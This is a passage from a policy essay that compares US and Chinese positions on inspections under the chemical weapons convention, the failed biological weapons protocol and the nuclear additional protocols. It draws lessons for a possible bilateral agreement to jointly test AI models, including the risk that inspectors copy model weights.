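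The critics thought Mahley had judged the protocol's effect on cheating by the wrong standard. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction* (2001), pointed out that the protocol aimed to make cheating harder, and that nobody had claimed it would catch every cheat. A government with a secret weapons programme would want to hide it in a commercial plant, where the purchases look innocent. If that plant had to be declared and could be visited, the government would have to move the programme to a secret site, which is riskier and more complicated to run. Rosenberg added that American negotiators had themselves weakened the text by insisting on exemptions for defence laboratories and a ban on taking samples during visits.

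I find the critics more convincing on secrets than on detection. Mahley's point about the number of possible sites is serious, and the FDA's record doesn't answer it. The FDA figures don't settle the question of secrets either, because American law protects a company that shows its production line to an American regulator, while a visiting team might include people from a rival company's country. Rosenberg makes a better comparison, to countries that import American medicines. They already sent their own inspectors to the factories, and companies let them in because they wanted the sales.

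In August 2000 scientists and drug company representatives published a joint article, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues' *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*. The industry accepted yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but it opposed visits made without any suspicion of a violation because they put its secrets and reputation at risk. It also wanted a law passed before ratification that would let a plant's managers, rather than the government, decide what visitors saw. Companies had become warier after a badly handled visit, coordinated by the State Department, to a Pfizer plant in 1994. The Defense Department and the CIA also had their own reasons to object.

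A 1999 congressional bill, quoted in a sidebar to the joint article, warned that "one bacterium strain can represent a large proportion of a company's investment" and that losing one during an inspection could cost billions. Someone who steals a few cells can grow as many more as they like. A valuable strain is the closest equivalent to a model's weights among the things inspectors might have seen in these three industries.

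China never had to make a final decision on the protocol. Rosenberg counted it among five countries that had significant objections to the text but had not rejected it, and she thought American opposition was giving them cover. Her article argues for the protocol, so it is not neutral about Chinese intentions, but it gives no sign that controlling its laboratories had made Beijing keen to open them.

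### Access at home was neither necessary nor enough

In the chemical case, the United States promised inspections first and passed the law for them afterwards. This contradicts the premise that a state can offer only access it has or can obtain, unless "can obtain" includes powers that a legislature has yet to create. The biological case shows the opposite failure, because the United States was unwilling to let in a few foreign teams even though it already had thousands of domestic inspections a year.

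The same could happen with AI. American negotiators could agree to joint tests before Congress had made testing compulsory, then use the agreement to argue for a law. But Beijing would be taking a risk. Other members of the chemical treaty had to wait three years for inspections of American commercial plants, but they had the reassurance that two-thirds of the Senate had already voted for the treaty. If the president signed an AI agreement alone, Beijing would not have that reassurance.

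Companies' incentives explain the American record at least as well as the government's earlier access. The chemical industry helped write the rules on "managed access", which let a plant protect its secrets if it makes every reasonable effort to answer inspectors' questions another way. The treaty also restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American companies had sales to lose if their government stayed out. The biological protocol offered drug makers the same kind of protection but much less to gain. On this evidence, the trade penalties that Trager and colleagues propose for AI might do more to get American developers to admit inspectors than another year of voluntary testing would.

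Drug companies' resistance could soften, though. An industry group later drew up detailed plans for trial inspections under the biological treaty, according to CSIS, an American think tank. By then, the US government had abandoned the negotiations.

George W. Bush's administration refused the biological protocol but brought the nuclear one into force, two weeks before he left office. His dislike of treaties, which Rosenberg blamed for the biological refusal, therefore doesn't fully explain it. The nuclear protocol let the United States exclude whatever it wanted without explaining why. The biological text had many protections, but no equally simple exemption for Washington.

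### Why a model is harder to inspect than a factory

An inspector can't take a chemical plant away, but someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. Congress refused to let even chemical samples leave the country, so it would probably be stricter about weights. De facto white-box access would follow the same principle because it rules out copying.

Inspectors under these treaties also knew what they were looking for. A member of the chemical treaty has promised not to make nerve gas, and a sample can show whether a plant contains any. China and the United States have no agreed list of forbidden AI capabilities, so their testers would first have to decide what counts as a dangerous result.

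The nuclear offers required less of China and the United States than an AI offer would. Both states were allowed to have nuclear weapons and could keep them away from the inspectors, who saw only civilian sites. But a civilian AI model may itself be dangerous. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in a rival's power grid, so a national security exclusion might cover the models that the other side most wanted to inspect.

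All three arrangements were multilateral, and their inspectors worked, or would have worked, for international organisations. The United States can object to an individual inspector, and a team from the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague is easier for it to accept than one sent by Chinese intelligence. A bilateral AI agreement would have no such intermediary unless the two governments created one or used an existing organisation.

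Three cases are also very few, and China had little separate choice in one and never had to make a final decision in another. Only the nuclear protocols clearly test whether the state with tighter control offers less, and China's smaller arsenal could explain why it offered less there.
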